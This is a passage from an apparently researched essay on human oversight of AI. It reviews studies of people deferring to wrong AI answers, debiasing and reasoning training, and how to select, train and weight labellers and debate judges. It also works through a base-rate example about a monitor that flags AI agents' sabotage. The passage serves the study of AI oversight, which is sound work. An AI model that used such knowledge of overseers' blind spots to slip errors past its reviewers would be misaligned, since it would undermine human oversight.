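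If most people follow the AI most of the time, they all score about the same as the AI, which leaves almost no variation in accuracy for a reasoning test to predict. A low correlation between ability and accuracy could then mean either that ability doesn't help or that people seldom used it. Researchers can separate these explanations by looking only at questions where the AI is wrong, or by recording people's own answers before they see the AI's.

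The two top scorers may also have been lucky or unusually diligent. The researchers recruited the ten separately instead of assigning people to groups at random, and nobody tested their reasoning. Still, if a larger study confirms the result, the best overseers would lose the most from seeing an AI's answer before doing their own research.

### Knowing the answer already

Prior knowledge can look like skilled oversight. In the 2022 experiment that Recchia and colleagues reanalysed, participants probably gained by answering the questions they knew and deferring to the chatbot on the rest. On factual questions, participants who answered correctly had sent an average of 4.5 messages, and those who answered incorrectly had sent 5.6. Each extra message was associated with 7% lower odds of being right, and with 15% lower odds when the original team repeated the experiment with a stronger model.

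People probably talk to the chatbot for longer when a question is hard, and they get hard questions wrong more often, so these figures don't show that questioning the chatbot did harm. But the pattern is what one would expect if much of the success came from questions people could answer without any conversation.

Suppose a person knows 30% of the answers on a four-option test and guesses the rest. Alone, they score about 48%. If a chatbot is right on 60% of questions of every kind, and the person defers to it whenever they don't know the answer, they score 30% + 0.7 × 60%, or 72%, which is 12 percentage points more than the chatbot alone. With a chatbot that is right on 95% of questions of every kind, the same person adds only 1.5 points. They add nothing if the chatbot correctly answers every question they know.

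The strategy can't explain all the results of the 2022 experiment. Participants also answered questions about long stories that they had no time to read in full, so they couldn't have known the answers beforehand. They still did better with the chatbot than they or the chatbot did alone, and the number of messages made no difference. On that task, they may have combined what they had read with what the chatbot told them.

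### Open-minded people and faulty plans

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) measured thinking dispositions instead of reasoning skill. They gave 214 people two questionnaires, on actively open-minded thinking (AOT) and need for cognition. Participants then reviewed an AI system's step-by-step plan, and the draft it had written from that plan, for each of five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article or tidying up council meeting minutes.

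Three of the five plans contained a deliberate fault, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft. The researchers counted participants' written feedback as accurate if it identified the fault or, when the plan had no fault, if it didn't report one.

Before giving this feedback, some participants did one or two exercises meant to make them think harder. One group picked a step in the plan and identified an assumption behind it. Another considered what would happen if a key step failed or changed. A third did both exercises, and a fourth did neither.

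Ghosh and colleagues report that people with higher AOT scores gave less accurate feedback, but other results from their statistical model suggest that its outcome variable may be reversed. As reported, each one-unit increase in AOT multiplied the odds of accurate feedback by 0.72, which would be surprising because AOT usually goes with better judgement.

| Exercise | Rank by actual accuracy | Accuracy according to the model |
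|---|---|---|
| Identify an assumption | 1st | 33% |
| Both exercises | 2nd | 42% |
| None | 3rd | 52% |
| Imagine a step failing | 4th | 58% |

The model's ranking of the four groups is the reverse of the ranking in the raw data. The model also shows people as more accurate on the three faulty plans, though they were less accurate on those. A statistical adjustment can change such rankings a little, but it is very unlikely to reverse them, especially as the groups had similar AOT scores. The simplest explanation is that the model was predicting mistakes instead of accurate feedback.

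If so, higher AOT went with more accurate feedback. Each unit would multiply the odds of accurate feedback by 1/0.72, or about 1.39, which would raise a person's accuracy from 50% to 58%. This would agree with the earlier finding that open-minded people were better at telling true claims about vaccination from false ones. Ghosh and colleagues also report that need for cognition went with slightly greater accuracy, though not significantly so (p = .07). That association would reverse too.

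This is an inference from the published figures, and only checking the original data could settle it. Until then, the study is only suggestive evidence that open-minded overseers are better, though it is poor evidence that they are worse.

The other finding about AOT doesn't have this problem, because the model and the raw data put the groups in broadly the same order. Before and after the exercise, participants rated how ready the AI's work was, and those with higher AOT scores were less likely to change their rating. Perhaps they had considered the alternatives before giving their first rating, and so learned little from the exercise. A developer who screened for people who often revise their verdicts might therefore miss some of the most careful ones.

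### Who gives in to a wrong answer

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) describes three experiments with 1,372 people in total. Participants answered questions adapted from the cognitive reflection test and could consult an AI assistant, which sometimes gave wrong answers. Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny.

According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, people were right about 46% of the time without an AI assistant, 71% of the time when the assistant was right, and about 31% of the time when it was wrong. The drop to 31% is as large as if a third of the people who would have solved the problem themselves had accepted the AI's wrong answer. Having the assistant also made people more confident, even when they were mistaken.

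People with more trust in AI were more likely to surrender, while those with higher fluid intelligence and greater need for cognition were less likely to. This is the clearest evidence so far that general reasoning ability protects people against an AI's mistakes.

The result may not extend to tasks that overseers can't do themselves. A person who can solve the bat-and-ball problem gets 5 cents, sees that the AI says 10, and knows that something is wrong without having to judge the AI's reasoning. Recchia and colleagues note that a more capable AI judge may likewise work out the answer without the debate. Scalable oversight is for questions that the overseer can't answer alone, so the experiment would need to be repeated with problems that even the most intelligent participants can't solve but might be able to check.

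Habit may also affect how much people rely on AI advice. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) reports that people who used generative AI more often in daily life relied more on its advice in an experiment, but their overall opinion of AI was unrelated to their reliance. Each participant received advice only twice, so the measure of reliance was rough. Still, the result suggests that asking applicants how often they use AI may be more informative than asking whether they trust it.

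### Whether money makes people more careful

If overseers make mistakes because they don't try hard enough, paying them for accuracy should help. In Recchia and colleagues' first study, half the participants knew they could earn a £6 bonus, and knowing this made no significant difference. But the bonus rewarded accuracy only indirectly. To earn it, a participant had to question the AI so well that another copy of it could imitate their approach and become at least ten percentage points more accurate on other questions. Nobody managed this, though one participant came within a fraction of a percentage point.

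Of the 106 freelancers, the last 39 earned an extra $15 for every correct answer, nearly as much as the basic fee. They averaged about 75%, compared with about 73% for the earlier recruits, and they too became more confident in the AI's wrong answers after their research. The researchers changed the instructions at the same time as the pay, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the bonus, but it does suggest that lack of effort was not the main problem.

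Shaw and Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* reports that in its third experiment, payment and feedback on each question improved participants' performance when the AI was right, but wrong advice still made them less accurate. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people with AI advice were also less willing to admit ignorance, even when the advice was wrong and they were paid for accuracy.

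A bonus can motivate overseers to search for longer, but they still have to notice which answers deserve a closer look and know what to search for.

### Experts also miss errors

Specialist knowledge seems to protect people more than money does, though far from completely. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

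| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestion was correct, radiologists' experience made almost no difference to their accuracy. When it was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely to be right as the least experienced, but they still erred more than half the time. Testing them only on cases where the AI was right would have hidden this difference. The experiment can't show whether experience helped by adding knowledge or by making radiologists more willing to disagree with the AI.

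*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) studied a case where missing knowledge can't be the whole explanation. Twelve people with degrees and teaching experience scored 12 educational videos on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI system's scores and reasons, said how much they agreed, and could change their own scores. The researchers had secretly replaced some of the AI's scores with ones at least two points too high or too low on a five-point scale.

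The experts disagreed with 44% of the wrong scores and 10% of the scores that were about right. They caught 29% of the errors when the score was off by two points and 55% when it was off by four. Dong and colleagues had kept only errors that a person could detect from the video, so the experts didn't need specialist knowledge to find them. The experts may have missed errors because they weren't paying enough attention or were unsure what score a video deserved. Their first ratings agreed only moderately with one another (Krippendorff's alpha = .38).

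Spotting one real mistake did require knowledge of biology. The narrator of a video said that cells copy their DNA during the first stage of meiosis, the process that produces eggs and sperm, but they copy it before meiosis begins. All 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one remarked that they didn't know enough biology to judge. The AI spotted the mistake. Neither more careful reading nor a higher score on a reasoning test would have helped these experts.

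The experts also seldom acted on their doubts or on the AI's good advice. They changed 21% of their scores when the AI was wrong and 17% when it was right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses a definition of appropriate reliance that requires people both to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and to act on the difference. The experts could tell the difference to some extent but rarely acted on it.

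How useful an overseer's doubts are also depends on how often the AI is wrong. If the AI errs in a fraction e of cases, and the overseer objects to a fraction c of its errors and a fraction f of its correct answers, most objections are justified only when

e > f / (c + f).

The experts rejected 44% of the AI's wrong answers (c = 0.44) and 10% of its right ones (f = 0.10), so their judgments would be more accurate than accepting every answer only if the AI were wrong more than about 19% of the time. The online workers in Recchia and colleagues' first study rejected 38% of the AI's wrong answers and 18% of its right ones, which puts their threshold at about 32%. The AI in that study was wrong only 25% of the time, so the workers would have done better to accept every answer.

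If the AI improved until it was wrong in only 2% of cases and the experts did not improve, only about 8% of their objections would be justified. The objections could still be useful if someone could check them easily, since they would point to nearly half of the remaining errors. But a developer who let every objection overrule the AI would make its output worse, unless the experts cut their false alarms from 10% to below 1% without missing more errors.

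## Whether reasoning training lasts and carries over to new tasks

A developer could teach the experts who missed the mistake about DNA copying in meiosis, but the next video would contain a different mistake. Training in reasoning seems more promising because one rule can apply to many subjects. It is worthwhile only if overseers still use the rule weeks later, on material unlike the lesson.

Retention means that the effect of training lasts. Suppose an overseer learns that most positive tests for a rare disease are false alarms. If they can still solve a problem about the disease test two months later, they have retained the lesson. If they can also solve the same kind of problem about a bank's fraud detector, that is near transfer, because only the subject has changed.

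Far transfer means applying the lesson to a different kind of task without a reminder. For example, the same overseer might review warnings from a program that watches AI agents for sabotage. If one action in 1,000 is sabotage, and the program flags 95% of sabotage and 1% of harmless actions, only about 9% of its warnings are real. The overseer has to recognize, without being told, that this is the same kind of problem as the disease one. Most oversight requires far transfer.

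### What training could mend

An overseer may lack the right rule (missing mindware), know it but fail to notice that it applies, or lack the mental capacity to carry it out. Different methods suit different failings.

| Method | What an overseer might get | What it could mend |
|---|---|---|
| Warning about a bias | A talk about how people trust confident prose | Failure to notice, if they remember the talk at the right moment |
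| Teaching a rule | A lesson on why small samples mislead | Missing mindware |
| Practice with feedback | Fifty answers to judge, with an explanation after each | Missing mindware and failure to notice |
| A prompt built into the task | A box asking why the answer might be wrong | Failure to notice, while the box is there |

None of these methods increases working memory, but practice can still help people with limited capacity because a familiar rule takes less effort to apply. Clearer presentation also helps. People reason better about medical tests, for example, when they see counts of patients instead of percentages.

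*Mitigating Cognitive Bias to Improve Organizational Decisions* (Fasolo, Heard and Scopelliti, 2025) distinguishes between changing the person who decides and changing how the choice is set up. A built-in prompt does the latter, so it doesn't depend on anyone's memory. *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* (Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet, 2021) reports that asking people why their first judgement could be wrong has reduced various biases.

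Feedback seems to need an explanation to improve people's accuracy. *Adieu Bias* (2024), which trained French speakers on reasoning problems, cites an experiment by Janssen and colleagues in which minimal feedback on people's answers to the bat-and-ball problem did not significantly change their accuracy. *Adieu Bias* suggests that many people already sense something wrong with their answer but don't know how to find the right one. That fits Meyer and Frederick's finding that many people still failed the problem after a hint that 10 cents was wrong. So a developer who only marks labellers' verdicts right or wrong may teach them little.

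Short explanations have done better, though the evidence is mixed. *Logical intuitions or matching heuristics* cites Isler and colleagues, who found that a brief explanation improved answers to the bat-and-ball problem and to base-rate problems. It also cites Franiatte and colleagues, who still found benefits several months later. Some of the improvement in such experiments may come from repetition. Participants in *Adieu Bias* solved 48 problems in a row, and the paper acknowledges that this alone may have taught some of them.

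### Teaching statistical rules

*The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems* (Fong, Krantz and Nisbett, 1986) reports four experiments on teaching the law of large numbers, the rule that large samples reflect a population better than small ones. An overseer needs this rule when deciding how far to trust an AI system. A system that answers 70% of questions correctly will get five in a row right about 17% of the time, but 20 in a row less than 0.1% of the time.

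Two of the experiments taught the rule in brief laboratory sessions, after which people used statistical reasoning more often and better. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Education and a Civil Society*, sessions of less than an hour are enough, and teachers can use either urns of coloured balls or concrete everyday problems.

One everyday problem is why a diner who has a superb first meal at a restaurant is often disappointed when she goes back. The answer is regression to the mean: an exceptional result usually owes something to luck, so the next one tends to be more ordinary. Suppose that meals score 6 out of 10 on average, and that scores for two meals at the same restaurant correlate at .5. After a first meal of 9, the best guess for the second is

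6 + 0.5 × (9 − 6) = 7.5.

A developer who hires the labellers with the highest scores on a short test should expect the same disappointment.

Longer education also seems to help. Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett, in *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning*, studied graduate students of law, medicine, psychology and chemistry, and found that training in psychology and medicine had large effects on reasoning. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination* cites a finding that undergraduates in the social sciences improved more in statistical reasoning over their degrees than those in the humanities or natural sciences. But students choose their own subjects, so some of these differences may come from the students rather than the teaching.

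*Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases* (Bishop, Feltz and Conway, 2026) followed students for 16 months after a one-semester course. It compared 113 critical thinking students with 284 students in other philosophy classes. The course taught five rules, including that a correlation doesn't establish a cause and that money already spent is no reason to continue.

Students first agreed to each rule in an easy case, such as someone who blames today's acne on yesterday's chocolate, and learned a rhyme for it, such as "Causal arguments have holes if they don't have controls". For the rest of the semester they practised on harder cases that mixed the rules together, so they had to work out which one applied. This kind of practice is for people who know a rule but fail to notice when they need it.

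Each argument in the tests consisted of some facts and a conclusion. In one, the facts were that crime in Moldova fell by 3% in the two years after a new law, and the conclusion was that the law reduced crime. Students rated how much reason the facts gave them to accept the conclusion, from 1 (none) to 7 (very strong). The tests included two sound arguments to check whether the course had simply made students doubt everything. Before the course, both groups gave the four weak arguments in the table average ratings between 4.3 and 5.5.

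| Argument | Trained, end of course | Others, end of course | Trained, 16 months later | Others, 16 months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak: takes correlation for cause | 2.73 | 4.65 | 3.39 | 4.98 |
| Weak: ignores regression to the mean | 2.04 | 4.96 | 3.18 | 4.25 |
| Weak: counts money already spent | 1.41 | 5.55 | 1.86 | 4.17 |
| Weak: ignores better alternatives | 2.24 | 5.65 | 2.32 | 4.95 |
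| Sound: about a cause | 3.97 | 4.24 | 3.68 | 4.17 |
| Sound: for a course of action | 5.88 | 6.12 | 5.57 | 6.27 |

Training made no significant difference on the fifth rule, about runs of luck, which both groups already applied well. The gains on the other four rules were much larger than is usual in debiasing studies.

Some of the change was indiscriminate doubt. After 16 months, trained students rated the weak causal argument 1.59 points lower than the others did, but they also rated the sound one 0.49 points lower. Their ability to tell the two apart had therefore improved by about 1.1 points. This figure is more relevant to an overseer, who must accept good answers as well as reject bad ones.

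The 16-month result comes from only 94 students, 28 of whom were trained. Students had chosen their own courses, one of the researchers taught the critical thinking classes, and only one question tested each rule. The later questions were new but kept the same layout of facts and conclusion, so the study shows that the training lasted and carried over to similar questions.

### Games and videos

A semester is a long time to train a labeller, but *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) tested training that takes a single session, using a computer game or a video. In one game, the player looks for a missing neighbour and makes decisions that can reveal bias. After each episode, experts explain the biases, and the player learns how biased their decisions were and works through practice problems.

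In one type of problem, a cake turned out well after the cook replaced the usual ingredients with margarine, honey and brown flour. To find out whether the honey was responsible, the player should bake the cake again with sugar and keep everything else the same.

*Debiasing Decisions* reports that the games reduced bias by at least 32% immediately and by at least 24% after two months or more. The videos reduced it by at least 19% at both times. People also improved on types of problem the training hadn't covered. Korteling and colleagues report samples of 196 and 192 people, and note that the anchoring questionnaire was too unreliable to use.

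Other teams got less consistent results. Korteling and colleagues describe two experiments by Rhodes and colleagues, with 301 and 325 people. In the first, four of five games reduced bias more than a video about the same biases did, measured after eight weeks. In the second, no game did better than the video after 12 weeks. People who had watched an unrelated video also became less biased over time, presumably because taking the test was practice. A study that compares people before and after training, without an untrained group, will therefore overstate the training's effect.

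Aczel and colleagues tried lessons that encouraged 154 people to recognise the same bias in different situations. After four weeks, their combined score on four statistical biases had improved, but they had not improved significantly on any single bias.

### A decision about a motor race

Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, tested whether training carries over to a very different task and setting. Business students at HEC Paris played the missing-neighbour game for 80 to 100 minutes. They also solved a business case in an ordinary class with a different teacher, and had no reason to connect the two.

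In the case, which is modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, the head of a racing team must decide whether to compete on a cold day despite a risk of engine failure. The possible winnings favour racing. One graph shows the temperatures at which engines failed, and on its own it looks inconclusive. Another shows the temperatures of races without failures. Only someone who compares the two graphs sees that the engine is almost certain to fail in the cold.

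Of the 108 students who hadn't yet played the game, 72.2% chose to race, compared with 58.8% of the 182 who had. *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* originally reported that trained students were 29% less likely to make the worse choice, but the journal's current abstract gives 19%, which matches the raw figures (58.8/72.2 = 0.81). The 19% is a relative reduction, though Korteling and colleagues treat it as the share of students who showed transfer. The absolute difference is 13.4 percentage points, so the game changed the decision of roughly one student in seven, and most trained students still chose to race.

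Students picked their own sessions, some of which fell after the class, so assignment to groups was not random. Trained students scored higher on the cognitive reflection test, although those scores didn't predict the decision. A stronger check included only the 50 students who played within a day of the case. Half of those who played before it chose to race, compared with 85.7% of those who played after it.

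The experiment supports transfer within about 11 days but provides little evidence about whether it lasts seven weeks. Among the 57 students who had trained 43 to 52 days earlier, 63.2% chose to race. Sellier and colleagues found no significant difference between this group and students who had trained more recently, but the group's rate was also only nine points below that of untrained students, with a margin of error of about 15 points.

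It is also unclear what the students learned. In their written explanations, trained students gave fewer arguments for racing than untrained students (1.45 on average, compared with 2.07), but not significantly more against it, and they paid no more attention to temperature. They may have become less inclined to build a one-sided case, or they may have become more cautious. Sellier and colleagues tested for caution by measuring confidence, but a person can be confident that the cautious choice is right. Adding a second case in which racing was the right choice would distinguish between the two explanations.

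### How little research tests lasting change

Korteling and colleagues screened 52 studies and found only 12 that measured bias at least two weeks after training. Eleven of the 12 used games or videos, mostly on the same few biases. Only the study by Sellier and colleagues met the review's standard for transfer, which required measuring participants on a realistic task outside the training without their realising it. Korteling and colleagues concluded that there was not enough evidence that such training improves real-life decisions.

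The count leaves out some relevant work. Korteling and colleagues excluded studies of better reasoning in general, including a 1991 follow-up by Fong and Nisbett, because these didn't set out to measure a named bias.

Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases*, reviewed 54 randomised trials with 10,941 participants. Across the 41 studies they could combine, training reduced bias by 0.26 standard deviations, which would make the average trained student less biased than about 60% of untrained ones. Every trial had an unclear or high risk of bias in its methods, and the researchers say it is still unclear whether the training transfers beyond the classroom.

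Psychologist Michael Noetel, one of the researchers, says in the University of Queensland's *Change my mind* (2025) that practice with feedback works better than lessons that only explain bias. The paper's summary is more cautious and states that more research is needed into which teaching methods work best.

One recent study, *A large-scale study and six-month follow-up of an intervention*, taught high school students, rather than the usual university volunteers, about causal illusions, such as believing in a remedy that makes no difference. If 60 of 80 people who take a remedy recover, and 15 of 20 who don't take it also recover, the recovery rate is 75% either way, but the 60 recoveries can make the remedy seem effective. Six months later, trained students were still less prone to the illusion on a task with a different set-up and subject. This is better evidence of lasting transfer than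 most game studies offer, though students still had to judge whether one thing caused another in the new task.

In *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025) trained more than half of one European country's national risk analysts, along with students of risk policy. The 40-minute session consisted of a short lecture and the racing case, used here for teaching rather than testing. Confirmation bias fell by similar amounts in the 56 analysts and 116 students who completed both questionnaires. But after training, analysts still gave biased answers to at least 35% of the questions, and students to at least 45%. The researchers tested everyone immediately after the session. They had no untrained group, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

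### What an hour of training did for forecasters

Forecasting is a better test than the racing case because excessive caution lowers a forecaster's score. From 2011 to 2015, US intelligence agencies sponsored tournaments in which volunteers estimated the chances of world events, such as the UN General Assembly recognising a Palestinian state by a certain date. The Good Judgment Project, a university team, recruited thousands of forecasters and experimented with ways to improve their forecasts.

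The tournaments used a version of the Brier score that adds the squared errors for both outcomes. If a forecaster gives probability p to what actually happens, the score on a yes-or-no question is

(1 − p)² + (1 − p)² = 2(1 − p)².

Lower is better. A forecaster who gives 75% to the right outcome scores 0.125, and one who always says 50% scores 0.5.

*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) examined more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people about 199 events. People who did well tended to keep doing well, so luck can't explain the differences. The better forecasters had higher cognitive ability, knew more about politics and were more open-minded. They also spent longer on each question and revised their forecasts more often. Everyone had at least a bachelor's degree and nearly two-thirds had some postgraduate training, so these traits mattered even within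 a well-educated group.

Frequent revision is a good sign only when there is something new to learn. News kept arriving during the tournaments, whereas reviewers in the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues saw the same plan and draft throughout. The experiment's finding that open-minded people were less likely to change their ratings of an AI's work therefore need not conflict with the revising habit.

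In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned forecasters to training or no training. The training took less than an hour and taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, average independent estimates, update in proportion to new evidence, and watch for common biases. Trained forecasters' Brier scores were 6% to 11% better than untrained forecasters'.

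A 10% improvement is modest. It would take a score from 0.40 to 0.36, which is like giving the right outcome a 58% chance instead of 55%. Still, few one-hour lessons improve performance on real events at all. In an earlier paper, Mellers and her colleagues reported that training improved calibration. It also improved resolution, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't, so forecasters had learned to do more than express less certainty.

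The benefit appeared in all four years, and each tournament ran for about nine months. But Collins notes in *Better forecasting* that training took place every year, so the results can't show how long one lesson would have lasted without a refresher. Forecasters were also practising throughout.

In a chapter on the project, Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues credit its victories to training and four other things: finding talented people, putting them in teams, grouping the best into elite teams, and combining forecasts with algorithms.

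Reasoning training may not mainly benefit the most intelligent people. Chang and colleagues cite a study of undergraduates in which gains in statistical reasoning correlated only .16 with college entrance test scores. The correlation was nearly statistically significant, and the true link could be somewhat stronger or absent.

Unlike most overseers, forecasters also eventually found out what happened and could see their scores and rank. A labeller who approves a persuasive but false answer may never learn that it was false. Telling labellers how often they agree with their colleagues is a poor substitute, because it rewards them for sharing the group's mistakes.

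People whose work lacks such feedback can gain experience without getting better at reasoning. Mellers and colleagues cite an experiment by Reyna and colleagues in which gain-or-loss wording swayed intelligence analysts more than students. But in a study by Heerma van Voss and colleagues, national risk analysts showed less confirmation bias than students, even on questions outside their field. An overseer's years of experience are therefore an unreliable sign of good judgement.

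### Whether people learn to reason or learn the test

Korteling and colleagues suspect that debiasing training often teaches a "trick" that works on certain tasks and leaves people's general thinking unchanged. For example, someone who has practised the four-card problem may look for the card that could break the rule in every similar puzzle, but still never ask what would count against an AI's safety report.

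Much of the evidence can't rule this out, because the tests resemble the lessons. The objection applies less to the forecasting results, because nobody could memorise the outcomes of events that hadn't happened yet, and the scores measured success at a real task. But the lessons and the test were both about forecasting, so this is near transfer. Sellier and colleagues tested people on a very different task, but it was a classroom exercise with no real consequences.

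In EducationHQ's *National curriculum's omission of cognitive biases a surprising oversight*, the psychologist John Sweller argues that no teaching method has been shown to produce a general ability to think critically, and that people think critically about a subject because they know a lot about it. Noetel replies that students can and should learn to make sound decisions, which includes learning how decisions go wrong.

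Both positions fit the evidence if training helps mainly when people are given the necessary facts. The racing case supplied both graphs, so students needed no knowledge of engines. The critical thinking tests also gave all the relevant facts. But the ibuprofen answer left out the warning about the kidneys, and a layperson trained to look for contrary evidence may still not know where to look. On Sweller's view, a developer should expect reasoning lessons to help more with judging debates, where an opponent supplies the contrary evidence, than with checking a single answer.

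### Myside bias

These trials don't show that training reduces myside bias. The games reduced "confirmation bias", but the trials measured it by how people test a hypothesis, such as which card to turn over or which cake to bake, and people don't have moral convictions about such questions. Korteling and colleagues similarly note that learning to test hypotheses properly may not reduce the broader tendency to favour one's existing beliefs. The racing case has the same limitation, since few students already have strong feelings about whether a fictional team should race.

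Training has made people more willing to admit their biases, but that may not make them fairer. In the study by Heerma van Voss and colleagues, people's bias blind spots were unrelated to their confirmation bias. Those whose blind spots shrank most after the training were no more likely than others to have become less biased.

Bishop and colleagues describe a political practice problem about whether capital punishment works. A student might answer it based on ideology, without noticing that it calls for the same causal rule as a question about an exercise regime. However, their test used a question about a crime law in Moldova, which few American students have a stake in.

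A direct test would reuse the design of the abortion experiment that Stanovich and colleagues reviewed. Trained and untrained people would grade equally good arguments for and against their own side, and researchers would compare how much each group favored its own side. Suppose that untrained people grade their own side one point higher on average, that this gap has a standard deviation of two points across people, and that training halves the average gap. Researchers would need about 250 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the change. A smaller gap among trained people would suggest that the bias comes at least partly from people failing to notice it, and not only from the strength of their convictions.

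## Selecting, training and assisting overseers

Even if general training in reasoning helps little, a developer can still get better verdicts from people by choosing better judges, training them on the exact task, combining their verdicts, giving them AI help, or changing what they have to judge.

| Approach | How it should help | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Better judges make fewer mistakes | The filter rewards the wrong quality, or skill in one subject doesn't carry over to another |
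| Training on the task | People stop relying on misleading cues | The AI's mistakes change and the lesson goes out of date |
| Combining verdicts | Unrelated mistakes cancel out | People share the same mistake |
| AI assistance | The assistant finds what people miss | People begin to accept whatever it tells them |
| Changing the task | People judge something simpler | The simpler question isn't the one that matters |

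### The search for superjudges

The idea of "superjudges" comes from forecasting. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell hoped to find, train or assemble debate judges as dependable as the best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project.

Forecasters eventually learn what happened, but debate is meant for questions with no other source of truth. Ideally, a developer could identify good judges without knowing the right answers. Irving and Askell suggest comparing a person's verdicts with those of other judges, people who had more time, or known experts.

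Comparing judges with one another can select the wrong people. Suppose that a misleading cue fools most judges on 30% of questions, so the majority is wrong on those and right on the rest. Ann resists the cue and is right on 80% of both kinds of question. Ben is right on 75% of the ordinary questions but only 40% of the misleading ones. Overall, Ann is right 80% of the time and Ben 64.5%. But their agreement with the majority is

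Ann: 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 20% = 62%
Ben: 0.7 × 75% + 0.3 × 60% = 70.5%.

A developer who kept the judges who agreed most with the others would keep Ben and drop Ann.

Tests with known answers avoid this problem, but they need to be long. Suppose that applicants' long-run accuracy averages 70%, with a standard deviation of eight percentage points. Hiring the top-scoring tenth would raise average accuracy by about five points with a four-question test, nine with 20 questions and 12 with 100.

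These gains apply only to the subject tested. Irving and Askell think judging skill must carry over to new subjects before anyone can trust debate, because advanced AI systems will raise questions that no test covered. They leave open whether it does. Expertise often fails to carry over, but skill in weighing arguments might be more general.

Evidence from earlier sections is mixed on whether skill at judging arguments carries over from one topic to another. People with higher SAT scores were better at judging the quality of arguments, which suggests a general skill, but people who are very biased on one issue aren't reliably biased on others. If skill at judging physics debates correlated .30 with skill at judging immigration debates, a nine-point gain on physics would shrink to less than three points on immigration.

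Relevant experience may sometimes matter more than general ability. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) tested whether people could tell 30 AI-written articles from 30 human-written ones with the same titles. Non-experts did about as well as chance, while five experienced users were highly accurate without extra training. Five people are too few to show that experience was the cause.

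Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, found no link between how well people recognised AI-written text and how often they used AI, perhaps because the question about use covered all purposes and not only writing. They also cite an earlier experiment in which people with higher fluid intelligence were better at recognising AI-written text.

### Whose values a filter leaves out

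Selecting overseers by ability may narrow the range of values that an AI system learns. People who do well on reasoning tests tend to have more schooling and may differ from others in politics, religion and taste. If they alone judge a chatbot's advice on raising children, the chatbot will learn their idea of a good upbringing. A reasoning test cannot show how much weight people should give to different basic moral considerations, and Irving and Askell cite research suggesting that political disagreements partly reflect differences in these weights.

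One answer to this objection is to send factual questions and value questions to different people. Suppose an AI system proposes a flood barrier that would destroy a riverside park. People with a strong record of judging evidence could decide whether the barrier would really halve the risk of flooding. A representative group of residents could then decide whether the lower risk is worth losing the park.

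The division is harder to make in preference labelling, because "Which answer is better?" is a question about both facts and values. Irving and Askell doubt that developers can separate the two cleanly. Values can also influence factual verdicts. An able judge who loves the park may look harder for faults in the evidence for the barrier, since ability doesn't reduce myside bias. A developer could therefore choose factual judges for their skill while making sure they hold a range of opinions on the issue.

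### Training people on the task itself

Early attempts to train people to recognise AI-written text were discouraging. Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, showed 780 online workers short stories, news articles and recipes written by people or by one of two OpenAI models. The workers identified the source 57.9% of the time when the model was GPT-2, but only 49.9% of the time when it was the newer GPT-3. They paid most attention to spelling, grammar and style, which helped little because GPT-3 wrote fluently. Workers sometimes cited the same quality, such as formality, as a reason for opposite conclusions.

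Clark and colleagues tried three kinds of brief training on another 1,170 workers. Some read advice about which cues to use, some practised on three single texts and read explanations of the answers, and some practised on pairs of texts. Practice on single texts worked best, but it raised accuracy to only 55%, and the gain wasn't significant for stories, news or recipes individually. *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (2022) reports that telling people whether they were right after each of 16 ratings made no difference.

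Milička and colleagues had more success. They showed 254 Czech speakers 17 pairs of texts, each pair with one text by a person and one by GPT-4o, and asked which one the person wrote. A randomly chosen group learned the answer after each pair. This group was right 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for the others, and improved as it went along.

The feedback seems to have worked by weakening many participants' false belief that the more readable text was the human one. Without feedback, participants' odds of being right were about eight times higher when they found the human text easier to read. With feedback, the odds were about three times higher. Labellers who trust confident prose rely on a similar cue, so feedback on answers with known errors might help them too.

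It isn't clear why feedback worked here but not in 2022. Seeing both texts side by side may have made the differences easier to learn, though Clark and colleagues also used pairs without much success. Milička and colleagues tested people during the training session, on text from a single AI model. What people learned might not last, and it might mislead them when a newer model writes differently. A developer would have to keep finding the latest system's mistakes and adding them to the training.

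### Giving some votes more weight

When several overseers judge the same answer, a developer can give more weight to those who are more likely to be right. If they make independent errors on a two-option question, the best weight for a person who is right with probability p is

ln(p / (1 − p)).

Someone who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, someone who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, and someone who guesses gets zero. If one person is right 90% of the time and four others 60%, a simple majority of the five is right only 79% of the time. With the best weights, the most accurate person outvotes the other four combined (2.20 to 1.62), and the group is right 90% of the time.

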